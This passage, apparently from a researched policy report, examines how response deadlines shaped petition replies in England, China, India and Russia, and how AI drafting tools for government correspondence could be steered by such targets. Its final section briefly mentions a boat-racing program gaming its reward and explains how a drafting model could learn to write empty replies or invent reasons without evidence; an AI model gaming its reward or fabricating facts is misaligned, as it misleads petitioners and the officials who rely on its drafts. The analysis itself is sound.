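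Staff distorted some decisions to achieve this. The chance of admission to hospital rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12% of its estimated level without the target. The time patients spent in hospital and the number of procedures they received did not increase by a statistically significant amount, so many of the extra admissions seem to have been nominal, made to meet the target. The government still had to pay for them, and total costs over 30 days rose by about 5%. If the benefit lasted only one year and caused no later costs, each year of life saved cost about $43,000.

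Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to find out whether shorter waits or extra admissions had saved lives, and the results suggest it was shorter waits. People with the most serious diagnoses had larger cuts in waiting time than others but no greater increase in admissions, and their deaths fell most. When the wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but shortened waits by about as much, and the reduction in deaths hardly changed.

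These estimates assume that the patients whom staff hurried under the limit resembled those who still exceeded it. The two groups were similar in age and how often they arrived by ambulance. The hurried patients had a slightly worse medical history, which would make the estimate of lives saved too low. The method also holds staff numbers and computer systems constant, so it estimates only the effect of the incentive, not the full difference from the years before the target. The clock started when patients entered the department, so the study probably missed any harm to people kept in ambulances outside or to others who needed those ambulances.

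False records explain little of the result. The researchers estimated that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1% of waiting times, and admissions, costs and deaths also changed at the four-hour mark. Bevan and Hood had listed a peak at four hours among the signs of gaming, but a similar peak a few years later included many patients whom the target had helped. A peak at a deadline can therefore show that the deadline changed behaviour, but not whether the change did harm.

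A later study of more than 5 million patients in England found that those who waited more than five hours before admission had a higher risk of death within 30 days. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* reports one extra death for every 82 patients delayed for six to eight hours. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, used the study to argue against NHS England's plan to abolish the four-hour target. The evidence is observational, so illnesses that both prolonged the wait and raised the risk of death may explain some of the difference.

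The 95% standard remains in force, but hospitals have not met it nationally since 2013–14. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), performance fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 and recovered to 74.9% in 2025–26. The latest interim goal is 85% by 2028–29. The auditors also found too little national measurement of whether patients get the right treatment at the right time once in hospital. The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for, watchdog finds* reports that the share of people waiting 12 hours or more has tripled since before the pandemic. This fits the prediction that cases already past a limit get less attention, but overcrowded wards and delayed discharges explain it more directly.

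### Where speed is part of the service

The assumption that B(0, t₂) = 0 fits emergency care badly, because seeing a patient with a stroke or a serious infection an hour sooner can help even if the doctor does nothing else differently. Staff must also act to stop the clock, by sending the patient home, to another hospital or to a ward. Even a patient whom they admit only to meet the target will have doctors and nurses on the ward. By contrast, when an officer closes a petition with an empty letter, nobody has to look at the problem again unless the petitioner complains.

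A hospital that runs out of beds and staff struggles to meet a four-hour target honestly. English hospitals have missed theirs for 12 years, so the government can at least see that something is wrong. The invented petition office still met every deadline after its staff was halved. An office with a good drafting tool may never miss a deadline, so the government can learn very little from its punctuality about whether it has enough people to investigate.

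Speed matters more for some petitions than others. Someone who wants a dangerous road repaired, or who has no money because a pension has stopped, benefits from a quick remedy. Someone disputing a land boundary probably needs an official to examine the old records properly, even if that takes another month. Prompt payment helps the pensioner most, and a prompt letter helps her only if it leads to payment, tells her something useful or lets her appeal.

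The case for deadlines is still strong in ordinary petition work. In a system like India's, even an empty letter gives the petitioner a right to appeal that silence does not. Without a deadline, officials may not use the extra time to investigate. A petition can sit untouched for six months while documents disappear and the petitioner writes again to ask what has happened, which creates more work for the same officials.

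Deadlines can also force managers to fix delays that they have tolerated for years. Long waits for treatment had been a problem in the British health service for four decades before England's star ratings. Two emergency consultants, Adrian Boyle and Ian Higginson, defended the four-hour target in a debate covered by Medical Xpress (2017). They recalled departments that were often full, with long waits and poor care, and argued that a simple limit kept patients moving through the whole system. After its introduction, hospitals installed software to track each patient's wait and appointed staff to monitor the times. A petition office might similarly find that a case waits two weeks to be assigned and then takes an investigator only two hours. Eliminating that wait would speed up the answer without making it worse.

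Evidence of gaming does not by itself justify scrapping a target, because the alternatives have flaws too. Bevan and Hood documented the gaming in detail but noted that the practical alternatives were "far from problem-free". They preferred to make targets harder to game.

Drafting tools strengthen the case for deadlines in one respect, by reducing the number of investigations lost to them. Suppose the invented office had 100 hours and no deadline, and wrote only to people whose petitions it had investigated. Without the tool, each case would take 3 hours, so the office could properly answer 33 people. If it had to reply to everyone on time, it could properly answer only 20, a loss of 13 investigations. With the tool, it could properly answer 39 people without a deadline and 38 with one, a loss of about one investigation, provided it keeps its 100 hours and uses the time it saves to investigate.

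## What deadlines did to petition offices before AI

China, India and Russia have set targets for petition offices for many years, and officials have written most of the replies themselves. The newest Indian and Chinese figures may include some replies drafted with AI, but most of the record predates AI drafting. Much of the record comes from the governments that set the targets, so it is better evidence of how fast offices closed cases than of what petitioners got.

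### China's rankings of petition numbers

People in China with a grievance can write to government offices or visit them under a system called *xinfang*, "letters and visits", and those who get nowhere locally have long travelled to Beijing. The country's most notorious petition target concerned the number of these petitioners rather than a deadline. From the mid-2000s, the national petition bureau ranked provinces by how many of their residents petitioned in the capital outside the approved channels. Provinces passed the pressure down, and county leaders could miss out on promotion if too many of their residents did this.

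An official could lower this number by settling grievances or by keeping people away from Beijing. Local governments sent staff to intercept petitioners, held some in unofficial "black jails", and paid to have visits struck from the register. In 2015 a court sentenced Xu Jie, a former deputy head of the national bureau, to 13 years in prison for taking bribes in return for favours, including help with petition cases. The legal scholar Carl Minzner argued in *Riots and Cover-Ups* (2009) that targets like these also encouraged petitioners to escalate, because a large protest damaged an official's record and was therefore a good way to get his attention.

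The bureau dropped the rankings in 2013. The evidence about them comes mainly from court cases, journalists and petitioners, so it shows that the abuses happened but not how often. It is also of little use for studying empty replies, because the rankings rewarded officials for having fewer petitions rather than for answering faster, and officials could keep petitions down without writing replies, for example by turning petitioners back at the railway station.

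### Beijing's three rates

In January 2019 Beijing began sending complaints from its 12345 hotline directly to subdistricts and townships, the lowest level of city government. The city scores them on how promptly they respond, how many problems they resolve and how many callers are satisfied. Officials have two hours to deal with an emergency and report back, 24 hours for failures of water, power, gas or heating, and seven days for most other requests. Cases involving several departments get 15 days, or up to 30 if they are especially complex.

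In *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system*, Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer followed one complaint through this process. A man they call Mr Wang reported rubbish dumped outside a factory. The case reached the township five minutes later, and officials accepted it within another four. They inspected the site the next day, and village staff cleared the rubbish. An official then telephoned Mr Wang and uploaded a recording in which he said he was satisfied. Finally, the hotline rang him to ask whether anyone had contacted him, whether the problem was solved and how satisfied he was. A polite letter noting his concern would have earned the township credit for promptness but probably little else.

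For ordinary requests, promptness made up 20% of the score, and resolution and satisfaction made up the rest. During the pandemic, the city raised the weight of promptness to 40% for COVID-19 requests, while satisfaction counted for only 20%. Each month the city's party secretary names the ten best and ten worst of 343 subdistricts and townships. One official with a low ranking had to explain himself to district leaders in six interviews within a week.

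The official results have improved greatly. The starting and 2022 figures come from the Chinese Academy of Social Science's *Putting People First for a Better Life Together* (2022), the 2024 figures from the Beijing government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025), and the latest from *北京 12345 市民服务热线 2025 年度数据分析报告* (2026), the annual report of 北京市政务服务和数据管理局, the city bureau responsible for the hotline.

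| Period | Resolution rate | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reform | 53% | 65% |
| 2022 | 94% | 95% |
| 2024 | 96.7% | 97% |
| 2025 | 97.3% | 97.7% |

Some of this improvement is almost certainly real. *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) describes how the hotline used to work. In 2017 a resident called repeatedly for two weeks about a blocked storm drain, and nobody came until her complaint spread on social media. A pothole on a busy road went unrepaired for nearly two months while three offices each insisted that another was responsible. By the end of 2022 the average time to resolve a complaint had fallen from more than 20 days to fewer than five. The share of multi-agency complaints that the agencies resolved jointly rose from 42% in 2017 to 78%.

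These are the city's own figures, but Li and colleagues also interviewed 42 people and spent more than 60 hours watching officials at work, and they found officials doing more than writing replies. At one meeting, the head of a street office put an overdue case on the screen and told a bureau chief, in front of the district's leaders, that his missing inspection report was lowering their scores. In another district, officials inspected air-conditioner drains in June so that fewer people would complain in July.

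The deadline does not explain all of the improvement, because the city changed officials' powers as well as their targets. According to the Chinese Academy of Social Science, an earlier stage of the reform gave subdistricts the right to summon and direct enforcement staff from other departments. Before that, a subdistrict office might have wanted to stop an illegal building but had no authority to do so.

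### Reasons to doubt the 97%

The officials who handle the complaints say they cannot resolve many of them. They told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues about people who wanted to overturn a school admissions decision or save an illegal building from demolition. One township official said that the public's demands often exceeded what his office could do. If such requests are common, it is hard to see how the city resolves 97% of complaints. Either they are rarer than officials believe, or the city leaves some out of the calculation, or callers say a problem is solved when it is not.

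The 2025 annual report does not explain how the bureau calculates either rate, and it changes one definition. The hotline received 25.8 million requests that year, 6.6% more than in 2024, but the number it sent to other bodies to handle fell by 15.3%, to 9.4 million. Part of that fall may come from the new definition, because according to a footnote, the bureau no longer counts requests handled by companies with their own fast-track channel. If the bureau calculates the rates only from the cases it sends out, removing a large group of them could change the rates without any change in the service.

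Callers may also hesitate to criticise. The hotline normally passes their surname and telephone number to the local officials, and hides their identity only if the complaint needs confidentiality, such as when it accuses an official. A resident who will need the same street office again has some reason to rate it generously. At the start of the reform, the satisfaction rate was 12 percentage points higher than the resolution rate. If both rates covered the same callers, at least 12% of them were satisfied even though nobody had solved their problem. Some may have accepted a good explanation, and others may have appreciated the attention.

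Li and colleagues warn that officials may choose quick fixes that close a file within seven days without addressing the cause. They base this on economic theory and research into other Chinese reforms, and did not count such cases in Beijing. Their institution also had a role in the reform, and Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues drew on a project that the city commissioned. The official figures differ slightly too. Li and colleagues give a resolution rate of 97% for the end of 2022, three points above the academy's figure, although one may cover a month and the other a longer period.

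When nearly every office scores above 90%, small differences decide the ranking. An official told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that only a few decimal points separated the offices, which made it extremely hard to stay in the top 100. Persuading a few callers to say "satisfied" could therefore help an office's rank as much as repairing a street.

A count similar to the old petition count has also survived. A daily report to the city's party committee lists the ten subdistricts and townships with the most requests and marks in red those that have moved up the list. The party secretary of one town on such a list had to attend meetings with the district's personnel and discipline departments and the city's personnel department. Local officials could therefore still benefit if fewer people complained, although they cannot control who calls the hotline.

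### Why Chinese officials answer

The two field experiments in China show what motivates officials to reply when nobody is ranking them on a caller's satisfaction. Chen, Pan and Xu posted requests for help with welfare benefits on the websites of 2,103 county governments, and about a third responded. In some randomly assigned versions, the writer warned that they might organise others or report the county to a higher level of government. Both threats raised the response rate considerably, but claiming to be a loyal, long-standing Communist Party member did not.

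Distelhorst and Hou sent requests to the online mailboxes of Chinese city mayors and compared the results with similar experiments elsewhere. The Chinese officials gave useful answers about as often as officials in democracies did. Distelhorst and Hou think this is because the government wants to know what people are unhappy about, and people will stop writing if nobody helps them. More calls to Beijing's hotline do not necessarily mean that more residents trust their street office, although by this reasoning growing use would be a sign that the hotline works. The hotline answers 64% of requests directly, without forwarding them, and many calls about ticket sellers and other online companies come from outside Beijing because the companies are registered in the city.

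Neither experiment varied the deadline, so they cannot show how a shorter one affects the content of a reply, but they do suggest that pressure from above matters. That pressure depends on what superiors know. Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen's *Concealing Corruption* (2018) compared grievances that people had posted online with a monitoring agency's internal reports to its superiors. The agency systematically left out accusations of corruption that implicated lower-level officials or their associates. It rarely falsified anything, so a supervisor who read only the reports would have found them accurate but missed some of the worst complaints.

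Iza Ding observed a different problem during fieldwork in a city's environmental protection bureau. Residents complained constantly about pollution, but the bureau had little power over the factories that caused it. Its staff answered the calls, visited the sites and were courteous and visibly busy. In a 2020 article Ding named this "performative governance", the use of words, gestures and other symbols to give the public an impression of good government. She expects it where an office faces close public scrutiny but has little capacity to act. An equally weak office that nobody is watching is free to do nothing.

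Hotline staff in two northern Chinese cities described something similar to a researcher between 2015 and 2017. Sixth Tone's *When China’s Fix-Everything Hotline Breaks Down*, a commentary based on this fieldwork, explains that operators could only forward a problem to the responsible department, though some callers wanted them to change a court ruling or settle a family quarrel. Operators were not allowed to refuse bluntly, so they listened and offered reassurance. In one city, a telecommunications company ran the hotline under a contract to answer at least 96% of calls, and trained its staff to let callers hear them smile. This probably made calling more pleasant, but it gave the staff no more power over the departments.

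### India's faster closures

India's average time to resolve a grievance continued its long fall in 2026, reaching 14 days, according to the Press Information Bureau. The number of grievances rose about ninefold over the decade to 2024, from 301,000 to 2.7 million a year. But the number of grievance officers grew even faster, from 10,232 in 2014 to more than 111,000 in 2025, and software replaced the manual forwarding of complaints. More officers and quicker routing would have cut the average even without a stricter deadline. An influx of simple complaints from people who had not bothered to file before would also have cut it.

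The bureau also reports that 76% of citizens were satisfied in the first half of 2026, but does not say which citizens. DARPG (2026) shows where such a figure comes from in its monthly report for April. Its call centre collected 177,787 responses between January and April from people whose cases had closed.

| Outcome recorded by the call centre | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not resolved | 76,407 | 43% |
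| Resolved, and the petitioner was dissatisfied | 24,784 | 14% |
| Resolved, and the petitioner was satisfied | 76,596 | 43% |

The 76% covers only petitioners whose cases were resolved. Of everyone who responded, 43% were satisfied and another 43% said their cases were unresolved. The replies to that second group may not all have been empty, since someone who asked for the impossible and received a well-reasoned refusal may still have told the call centre that the problem was unresolved. Even so, the official record of closures greatly overstates how many problems were solved. The states may do worse, since Tech Observer's *CPGRAMS data* (2026) reports that 36% of their petitioners were dissatisfied with resolved cases, compared with 23% for central ministries in April.

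In March 2025, two members of India's upper house asked the government how it would stop faster closures from harming quality. In his answer, which appears in DARPG's *Centralized Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System* (2025), the minister pointed to the feedback calls, monthly rankings of ministries, and reviews by the most senior civil servant in each ministry. Those reviews resolved only 1,690 cases in the 14 months to April 2026, while central ministries closed about 189,000 in April alone.

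The minister also said the government had limited how many grievances one person could file in a month, to control "repetitive/habitual complaints". Some people do misuse the system, but reasonable people also file again after an empty reply, especially if their one appeal has failed. A cap makes these repeat petitions harder to file and therefore harder to count.

### A fast department and a slow one

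DARPG ranks ministries each month with an index of 11 indicators, none of which depends on anyone reading the replies. Closing cases within 21 days with an Action Taken Report has the largest weight, about 20% of the total. Together with the speed and completion of other work, such as appeals and corruption cases, it makes up 45%. A low rate of appeals counts for 15%, and the results of the feedback calls for another 15%. The index treats "partial resolution" and "delayed resolution" as satisfied responses.

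The Department of Telecommunications ranked first among the 40 larger ministries and departments in April 2026. It had closed 87% of its cases on time with a report, but petitioners filed appeals equal to 32% of the cases it resolved, one of the highest rates in the government, and were counted as satisfied in only 49% of its feedback calls. The Ministry of Petroleum and Natural Gas ranked 37th. It closed 13% of its cases on time with a report, but its appeal rate was 9%, and petitioners were counted as satisfied in 68% of its feedback calls.

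The comparison shows that a department can top this index while a large share of its petitioners are still trying to get an answer. But two departments are too few to prove that speed causes bad replies. They deal with different problems, and a gas delivery may be easier to fix than a weak telephone signal. The petroleum ministry's appeal rate may also be low partly because it had not yet closed some cases, since people appeal after closure.

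DARPG counts only closures that come with a report, so ministries can't improve their figures by closing cases without one. The Ministry of Home Affairs closed 6,210 cases within the time limit in April, but only 1,641 of them with a report. The Ministry of Power took an average of two days to close a case in the first four months of the year, and in April only about a fifth of its prompt closures had a report. Both ministries probably receive many complaints about local police forces or electricity suppliers, which belong to the states, so a two-day closure may mean little more than that the ministry passed the complaint on quickly.

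### Half a million recurring complaints

The April report also comes closest to examining what Indian replies said. DARPG picked the ten most common types of complaint between 2022 and 2025, which together accounted for more than 501,000 grievances. For each type, it read about 50 randomly chosen Action Taken Reports, along with the petitioners' feedback. Almost half of the grievances concerned PM-KISAN, which pays farmers income support in instalments.

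| Complaint | Grievances, 2022–2025 | What DARPG found in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Farm payments that stopped after a few instalments | 152,102 | A standard reply forwarding the case to the state government; the same farmers filed again |
| Tax refunds and wrong tax demands | 67,776 | Some cases marked disposed after an internal order, before the refund reached the bank |
| Delayed withdrawals from the provident fund, a workers' savings scheme | 43,691 | Mostly automatic forwarding to regional offices; some people filed three or four times |
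| Poor mobile network coverage | 31,223 | Several cases closed with general assurances about improving the network |
| Misconduct by bank staff | 30,690 | Stock replies, often without clear signs of an inquiry |
| Wrong personal details in provident fund records | 24,802 | Cases marked resolved although the records appeared unchanged |

These are empty replies by almost any definition. In the bank cases, officers closed allegations of harassment or bribery with remarks such as "reply attached" or "customer has been suitably communicated". In the tax cases, the assessing officer received a stock instruction to act and upload a report, and nobody checked whether he had. The refund cases differ a little because an official had decided something, but the case closed before the taxpayer could tell whether the money would arrive.

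The department that runs the system had reason to present it well, so its criticisms deserve some weight. It concluded that "procedural disposal does not reliably restore instalment payments". But it did not say how many of the 50 reports in each sample were empty, so nobody can calculate the share of empty reports. It also chose these categories because people kept complaining about them, so ordinary grievances may get better answers. In some of its findings, the department repeated petitioners' allegations without checking them against the payment records.

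In one category, farmers waiting for state officials to approve their documents, DARPG compared satisfied petitioners with unsatisfied ones. The unsatisfied had received vague remarks while their case moved from one level of government to another. The satisfied had dealt with officials who checked the facts, explained the position clearly and helped them with the process. These farmers were waiting for their own money and apparently cared whether a reply answered their question, unlike the Americans in Costa's experiments, who read somebody else's letter and hardly cared.

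### Russia's formal brush-off

Russians call an empty reply an *otpiska*, a formal answer that an official writes to be rid of the matter. The word has been used this way since at least the 1930s. In a typical *otpiska*, the official thanks the petitioner, cites several laws, and says that the authority has considered the appeal or sent it to the body responsible for it. Both the acknowledgement and the 400-word sympathetic letter to the pensioner would qualify.

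Russia's Federal Law 59-FZ already forbids empty replies by requiring an answer that addresses the substance of the questions. It also bars an authority from forwarding a complaint to the official it concerns. Since 2011, officials who break the rules on handling appeals have faced fines of 5,000 to 10,000 roubles. A prosecutor can prove that a reply was late by comparing two dates, but proving that it was empty requires reading the correspondence and arguing about what a proper answer would have contained. An official who fears a fine might naturally worry more about meeting the deadline than about answering the questions.

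Elena Bogdanova argues in *Complaints to the Authorities in Russia* (2021) that Russians still take their problems to the authorities much as Soviet citizens did, although the country now has courts and modern legal procedures that should offer a stronger remedy. An appeal is free and needs no lawyer, and occasionally a senior official intervenes and solves the problem, so people have a reason to keep writing even if they expect an otpiska. They may write to the president's office, which sends the letter down to the same region that dismissed them the first time.

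The otpiska is much older than the 2006 law that set the 30-day limit. Earlier deadlines may still have contributed to it, since a Soviet decree of 1968 generally gave officials a month to deal with a complaint. Russia therefore offers no period without deadlines to compare with the present. Scholarly and legal accounts show that the practice is familiar and persistent, but they do not measure its share of all replies.

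### Did the deadlines cause the empty replies?

To find out properly whether shorter deadlines lead to more empty replies, someone would have to compare the content of replies that similar officials wrote under different time limits. India shortened its limit in August 2024, and its government holds the replies from before and after, so it could make this comparison. The published figures are only a rough substitute. If the shorter limit had led to many more empty replies, people should have filed more repeat complaints. DARPG gives 2024 and 2025 figures for eight of its ten recurring categories. Complaints fell in seven of them and rose in the eighth, network coverage, from 4,658 to 19,687.

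The fall could mean that the deadlines worked, but there are other possible explanations. Between March and July 2025, DARPG introduced new complaint categories for every ministry concerned, so some complaints may have moved to a different heading. The cap on filings could also have reduced the numbers. Some people may have lost hope, which DARPG suggests as one possible reason for the fall in complaints about bank fraud.

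Much of what went wrong in the recurring cases happened because the departments lacked the power to fix the problems. The agriculture department cannot correct a state's land records, and the banking department mostly passes complaints to banks and their regulator. Removing the deadline would not have given either department more authority. In Beijing, results improved after the city gave local officials more control over other departments, which also suggests that power matters a great deal.

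An officer who cannot solve a problem can still write a substantive reply. He can tell the farmer that her name is spelled differently in the land register, that the district office must correct it, and that he will leave the case open until it does. Some officials handling the document cases did investigate and explain, though they worked in the same divided system as those who sent vague remarks. Lack of power can explain why the payment did not arrive, but not why the reply was vague or why the officer recorded the case as disposed.

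Lack of money and staff is harder to assess. India's Department of Consumer Affairs received about 115 new grievances per officer in April 2026, more than any other large department. It closed 75% of its cases on time with a report and ranked fifth, but 57% of the people who gave feedback said their problem was unresolved. Overworked officers under pressure to close cases would produce roughly this result. But the agricultural research department had two officers for every new grievance and closed only 14% on time with a report. These ratios are a crude measure of resources, because they don't account for how much time each listed officer has for grievances, but a shortage of officers cannot be the whole problem.

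Political avoidance should show up most clearly in complaints that accuse officials or challenge a policy. Pan and Chen found this pattern in what Chinese officials hid from their superiors, and the weak inquiries into Indian bank staff may be a milder example. Political avoidance does not explain most of India's recurring complaints well, because they are about late payments, wrong names and weak telephone signals, which officials risk little politically by answering.

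The most likely explanation combines these causes. Officials often lacked the power or time to fix a problem, and sometimes preferred not to look into it. The deadline then required them to produce something by a certain day, and the rules let them close the case with almost any document. India's figures fit this explanation well, and Russia's otpiska fits it loosely. Beijing's experience suggests that officials behave differently when the caller's answer affects their score, even if that answer is not always reliable.

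Emergency staff in English hospitals could respond to a time limit by treating patients sooner. An officer who can only forward a farmer's complaint can forward and close it faster, but the farmer will still be waiting for the district office to correct her name.

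## How AI drafting tools are built and how a target can shape their replies

A drafting tool could write to that farmer within a minute. Whether the letter told her anything new would depend on what information the tool had and what an official added. Governments have published more about the time these tools save than about the replies they produce, so claims about what the replies contain are still based mostly on how the tools are designed.

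### Tools that draft replies

National Information Technologies, which develops Kazakhstan's e-Otinish platform, also built the platform's AI assistant. According to eGov.kz, the assistant summarises each petition, categorises it, labels its tone as negative, neutral or positive, and drafts a reply using a government knowledge base and a database of laws. The Office of the Government, several ministries and a state corporation have piloted it since 19 May 2025.

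The pilot has processed more than 65,000 petitions. "Processed" could mean the assistant drafted replies to all of them, or only summarised or sorted many of them. The number is small compared with the more than 5 million petitions that eGov.kz reports for 2025.

Britain's Department for Education describes its own tool more fully in a public record from December 2025, DfE's *Correspondence Drafter*. A staff member pastes in an email from the public. Software converts the email into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares that list with lists made the same way from passages in the department's briefing packs. It sends the email and the closest passages to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which drafts a reply. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the department change the answers by replacing a briefing pack, without changing the model. The staff member can edit or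 rewrite the draft before copying it into an email and checking it again.

The department expects the tool to cut drafting time from about 30 minutes to one. It receives about 1,000 queries a month and thinks the finished tool could handle 800, saving about 387 hours of drafting a month. At the time of the record, the tool used four briefing documents, with about 400 planned, and user testing had not begun. Developers had compared its answers with expected ones, but the record includes no scores. Schools Week's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails* reports that it is unclear whether the tool will answer formal complaints. In March 2026, a minister told Parliament that the government as a whole was still exploring how language models could help departments answer the public (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

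The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, has connected its drafting tool to its case records. Its *Correspondence Drafting Tool* (2025) explains that the software chooses a standard template, fills in the required case details and puts legal language into plain English. Trained staff then review, amend and approve the letter in several stages. The pilot had 30 users and had handled 230 requests. The average output was about 86 tokens, or perhaps 65 words, which suggests that the model mostly fills in short passages. Many of these letters go to people involved in a prosecution and are not answers to petitions, but the design would suit a petition office.

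South Korea's national petition portal, e-People, receives more than 10 million complaints a year. In June 2025 the commission that runs it launched a pilot tool that picks out a complaint's main points and drafts a reply in an administrative style (IOI, *ACRC Introduces Generative AI to the e-People System*). The agriculture ministry has since built its own system, which went into full operation in September 2026. Kim Seon-guk (2026), in *연 1만7000건 농식품 민원, AI가 읽고 답변 초안까지 만든다*, reports that it draws on about 500,000 past replies, laws, court rulings and guidelines. It recommends a department for each complaint, explains the choice and drafts an answer. It also shows the official similar past replies and the relevant law to help check the draft.

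| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who checks it | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, e-Otinish assistant | Petition, knowledge base, laws | Summary, category, preliminary reply | Officials, who can rate the drafts | Over 65,000 petitions processed |
| Britain, education department | Email, briefing packs | Draft email | The member of staff who sends it | Estimated drafting time only |
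| Britain, Crown Prosecution Service | Case records, templates | Draft letter or email | Staff, in several stages | Numbers of users and requests |
| South Korea, e-People | Complaint | Draft with the handler's name, department and telephone number | The handler | None |
| South Korea, agriculture ministry | Complaint, past replies, laws, rulings | Suggested department, draft, supporting sources | The official responsible | Expected benefits only |

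None of these results shows how many replies answered what the petitioner asked.

### Tools that sort, route or take down complaints

Many other AI systems for complaints do not write the official's reply. India's Samadhan Didi, for example, helps people file a complaint. In Gwangju, a South Korean city near Seoul, a chatbot and a telephone bot answer simple questions, take reports of illegal parking or dead animals, and forward them to the right department, according to Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju City Becomes First in Korea to Launch Generative AI Administrative Services*. The British foreign office's tool identifies the type of letter, enters details in the case system and looks up earlier replies, according to FCDO's *Correspondence Triage*. Akchabar's *Kazakhstan to Deploy Artificial Intelligence for Citizen Complaint Analysis* (2025) reports that Kazakhstan's prosecutors have a separate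 project to sort e-Otinish petitions into more than 2,500 categories by the end of 2026.

These tools can shorten the wait before an investigation begins, which is useful where petitions spend days in the wrong office. A ministry could therefore report faster replies "thanks to AI" even if its officials still wrote every letter.

Shanghai's plans for its 12345 hotline are mainly of this kind. The city's tender for AI services in 2026 covers 400 operators' desks. One function turns a caller's words into a work order, the record that goes to the responsible department. Four desks used it in 2024, and the city began extending it to 80 in 2025. The tender also includes automatic replies to policy enquiries and automatic archiving of messages that the software judges invalid or abusive. The archiving could do more harm than a bad draft, because an angry resident with a real grievance might get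 no reply at all. The tender also cites an instruction from city leaders to raise satisfaction to 90%. A stricter filter could raise the score without helping anyone if archived messages are left out of the satisfaction survey.

Chinese researchers have also built a hotline system that separates enquiries from complaints and suggestions before answering. Xiong, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *Government affairs hotline question answering system based on knowledge-enhanced large language model* that its answer recall was 55.4% higher than that of a smaller model trained for the task, and its human ratings were 27.3% higher than those of Doubao, a commercial chatbot. Recall usually measures how much of a reference answer a system reproduces, which is a reasonable test for an enquiry about opening hours but cannot show whether anyone has fixed a caller's broken street light.

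### What a tool can say without the case file

Suppose the pensioner's ministry has a tool that receives only her letter, the scheme's rules and some approved sentences. The best honest letter the tool can write on its own is close to the sympathetic 400-word letter, with a line on how to appeal.

A second pensioner might send exactly the same letter. The first lost her pension because she missed a proof of life, and the second because a clerk mistyped her account number. The tool receives identical information about both, so it cannot give each woman the right reason. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but even they cannot work out from her letter what a clerk typed.

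An empty draft is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tuned a tool to meet a deadline, because the tool may lack the facts. These two causes need different remedies. Retraining the model will not supply a missing pension record, and a model that has learned to write vaguely will still do so once it has the record.

Some petitions can be answered fully from a briefing pack, without a case file. For example, a parent might ask the education department which children qualify for free school meals. Such questions may make up much of the department's correspondence. But the pack does not contain the facts needed to tell a parent why a particular school rejected her son.

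The department's tool should reply "Sorry this information is not available within the briefing pack" when a query is unrelated to the topics in its documents. School admissions is one of those topics, so the rejected boy's mother might receive an accurate summary of the admissions rules even if the tool lacks the facts needed to answer her questions. A stricter safeguard would check each question separately and leave a gap wherever the tool lacked the information to answer.

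Connecting the tool to case records, as the Crown Prosecution Service has done, would often supply those facts, but it also exposes private information to another system. The service limits this exposure by giving the tool only the data it needs and deleting that data once staff have finished the letter.

Records can be wrong too. If a clerk has recorded the pensioner as dead, a connected tool could tell her that the ministry stopped her pension because she died. That reason would be specific to her and match her file, but someone would still have to investigate. A reviewer would be unlikely to miss this mistake, but could much more easily overlook a wrong date or account number.

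### Five routes from a target to the text

The boat-racing program learned to collect points because its developers trained it with those points as its reward. An office with a 15-day limit normally installs a language model that a company has already trained, and the model drafts replies from the text and instructions it receives. The limit puts pressure on the officials, but it can influence a draft only if someone mentions it to the model, or selects or adjusts the model by its effect on closures.

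A target can shape AI-drafted replies through at least five routes: past replies, officials' ratings, instructions, purchasing decisions and an agent's goals. This account is based on how these systems work in general, because nobody has published a study that traces these routes in AI-drafted petition replies.

Developers can train a model further on pairs of petitions and past official replies. They adjust the model so that, given each petition, the words the official wrote become more likely. If officials wrote many of those replies in a hurry to meet a deadline, the model learns to imitate hurried replies, even without any information about the deadline.

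Developers who remove empty replies from the training data would also need to include the facts that each officer had when he wrote. Suppose an office has 100 past replies about stopped pensions. Thirty are the same stock letter, and the other 70 each give a different, correct reason that an officer found in a pension file. A model that favours the likeliest complete letter will reproduce the stock letter, because it is the most common text. But models write a word at a time, so one might instead begin "Your pension stopped because", as most of the officers did, and then have to supply a reason. If the training pairs did not include the pension files, the model has learned to give specific reasons without evidence, and it may make one up. Training only on the 70 good letters could therefore replace empty replies with false ones.

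A tool can copy old replies without further training. The agriculture ministry's system shows officials similar past answers, and the foreign office's tool looks them up. Good precedents help officials treat people consistently, but officials can also easily reuse a bad one as another stock letter.

Ratings can have a similar effect. In one common method, developers train a second model to predict which of two drafts people will prefer, then adjust the drafting model to produce drafts that should score well. An officer with 40 cases due on Friday might have to choose between a smooth, general letter that is ready to send and a draft that leaves a blank for the reason and asks him to check the pension record, which would take two hours. If he and his colleagues prefer smooth letters, the drafting model will learn to avoid blanks. The wording of the question could also affect their ratings,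 because "Is this ready to send?" favours the smooth letter much more than "Does this answer every request with facts from the file?"

Instructions and templates are easier to inspect. A manager might tell the model to write a complete reply that lets the officer close the case, which encourages text that sounds final even if nobody has made a decision. Approved lines can have the same effect less openly, because a letter made from them is safe to send even if it doesn't answer the question. The e-People drafts must include the handler's name, department and telephone number, which are useful to the petitioner but would fit every case that official handles.

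A template can also make empty replies harder to send. The Crown Prosecution Service's templates have fields for mandatory information. A pension ministry could require the date a pension stopped and the reason, and set the software not to produce a letter until both fields are filled in.

A target can also influence which tool an office buys or keeps. In a hypothetical example, one tool always produces a finished letter in a minute. A second tool does the same for six petitions in ten, but for the other four it prompts the officer to find a missing fact, which takes another 30 minutes. The average time per letter is one minute with the first tool and 13 minutes with the second. A manager who compares only these averages will choose the tool that never prompts for missing facts, even if neither developer thought about the deadline.

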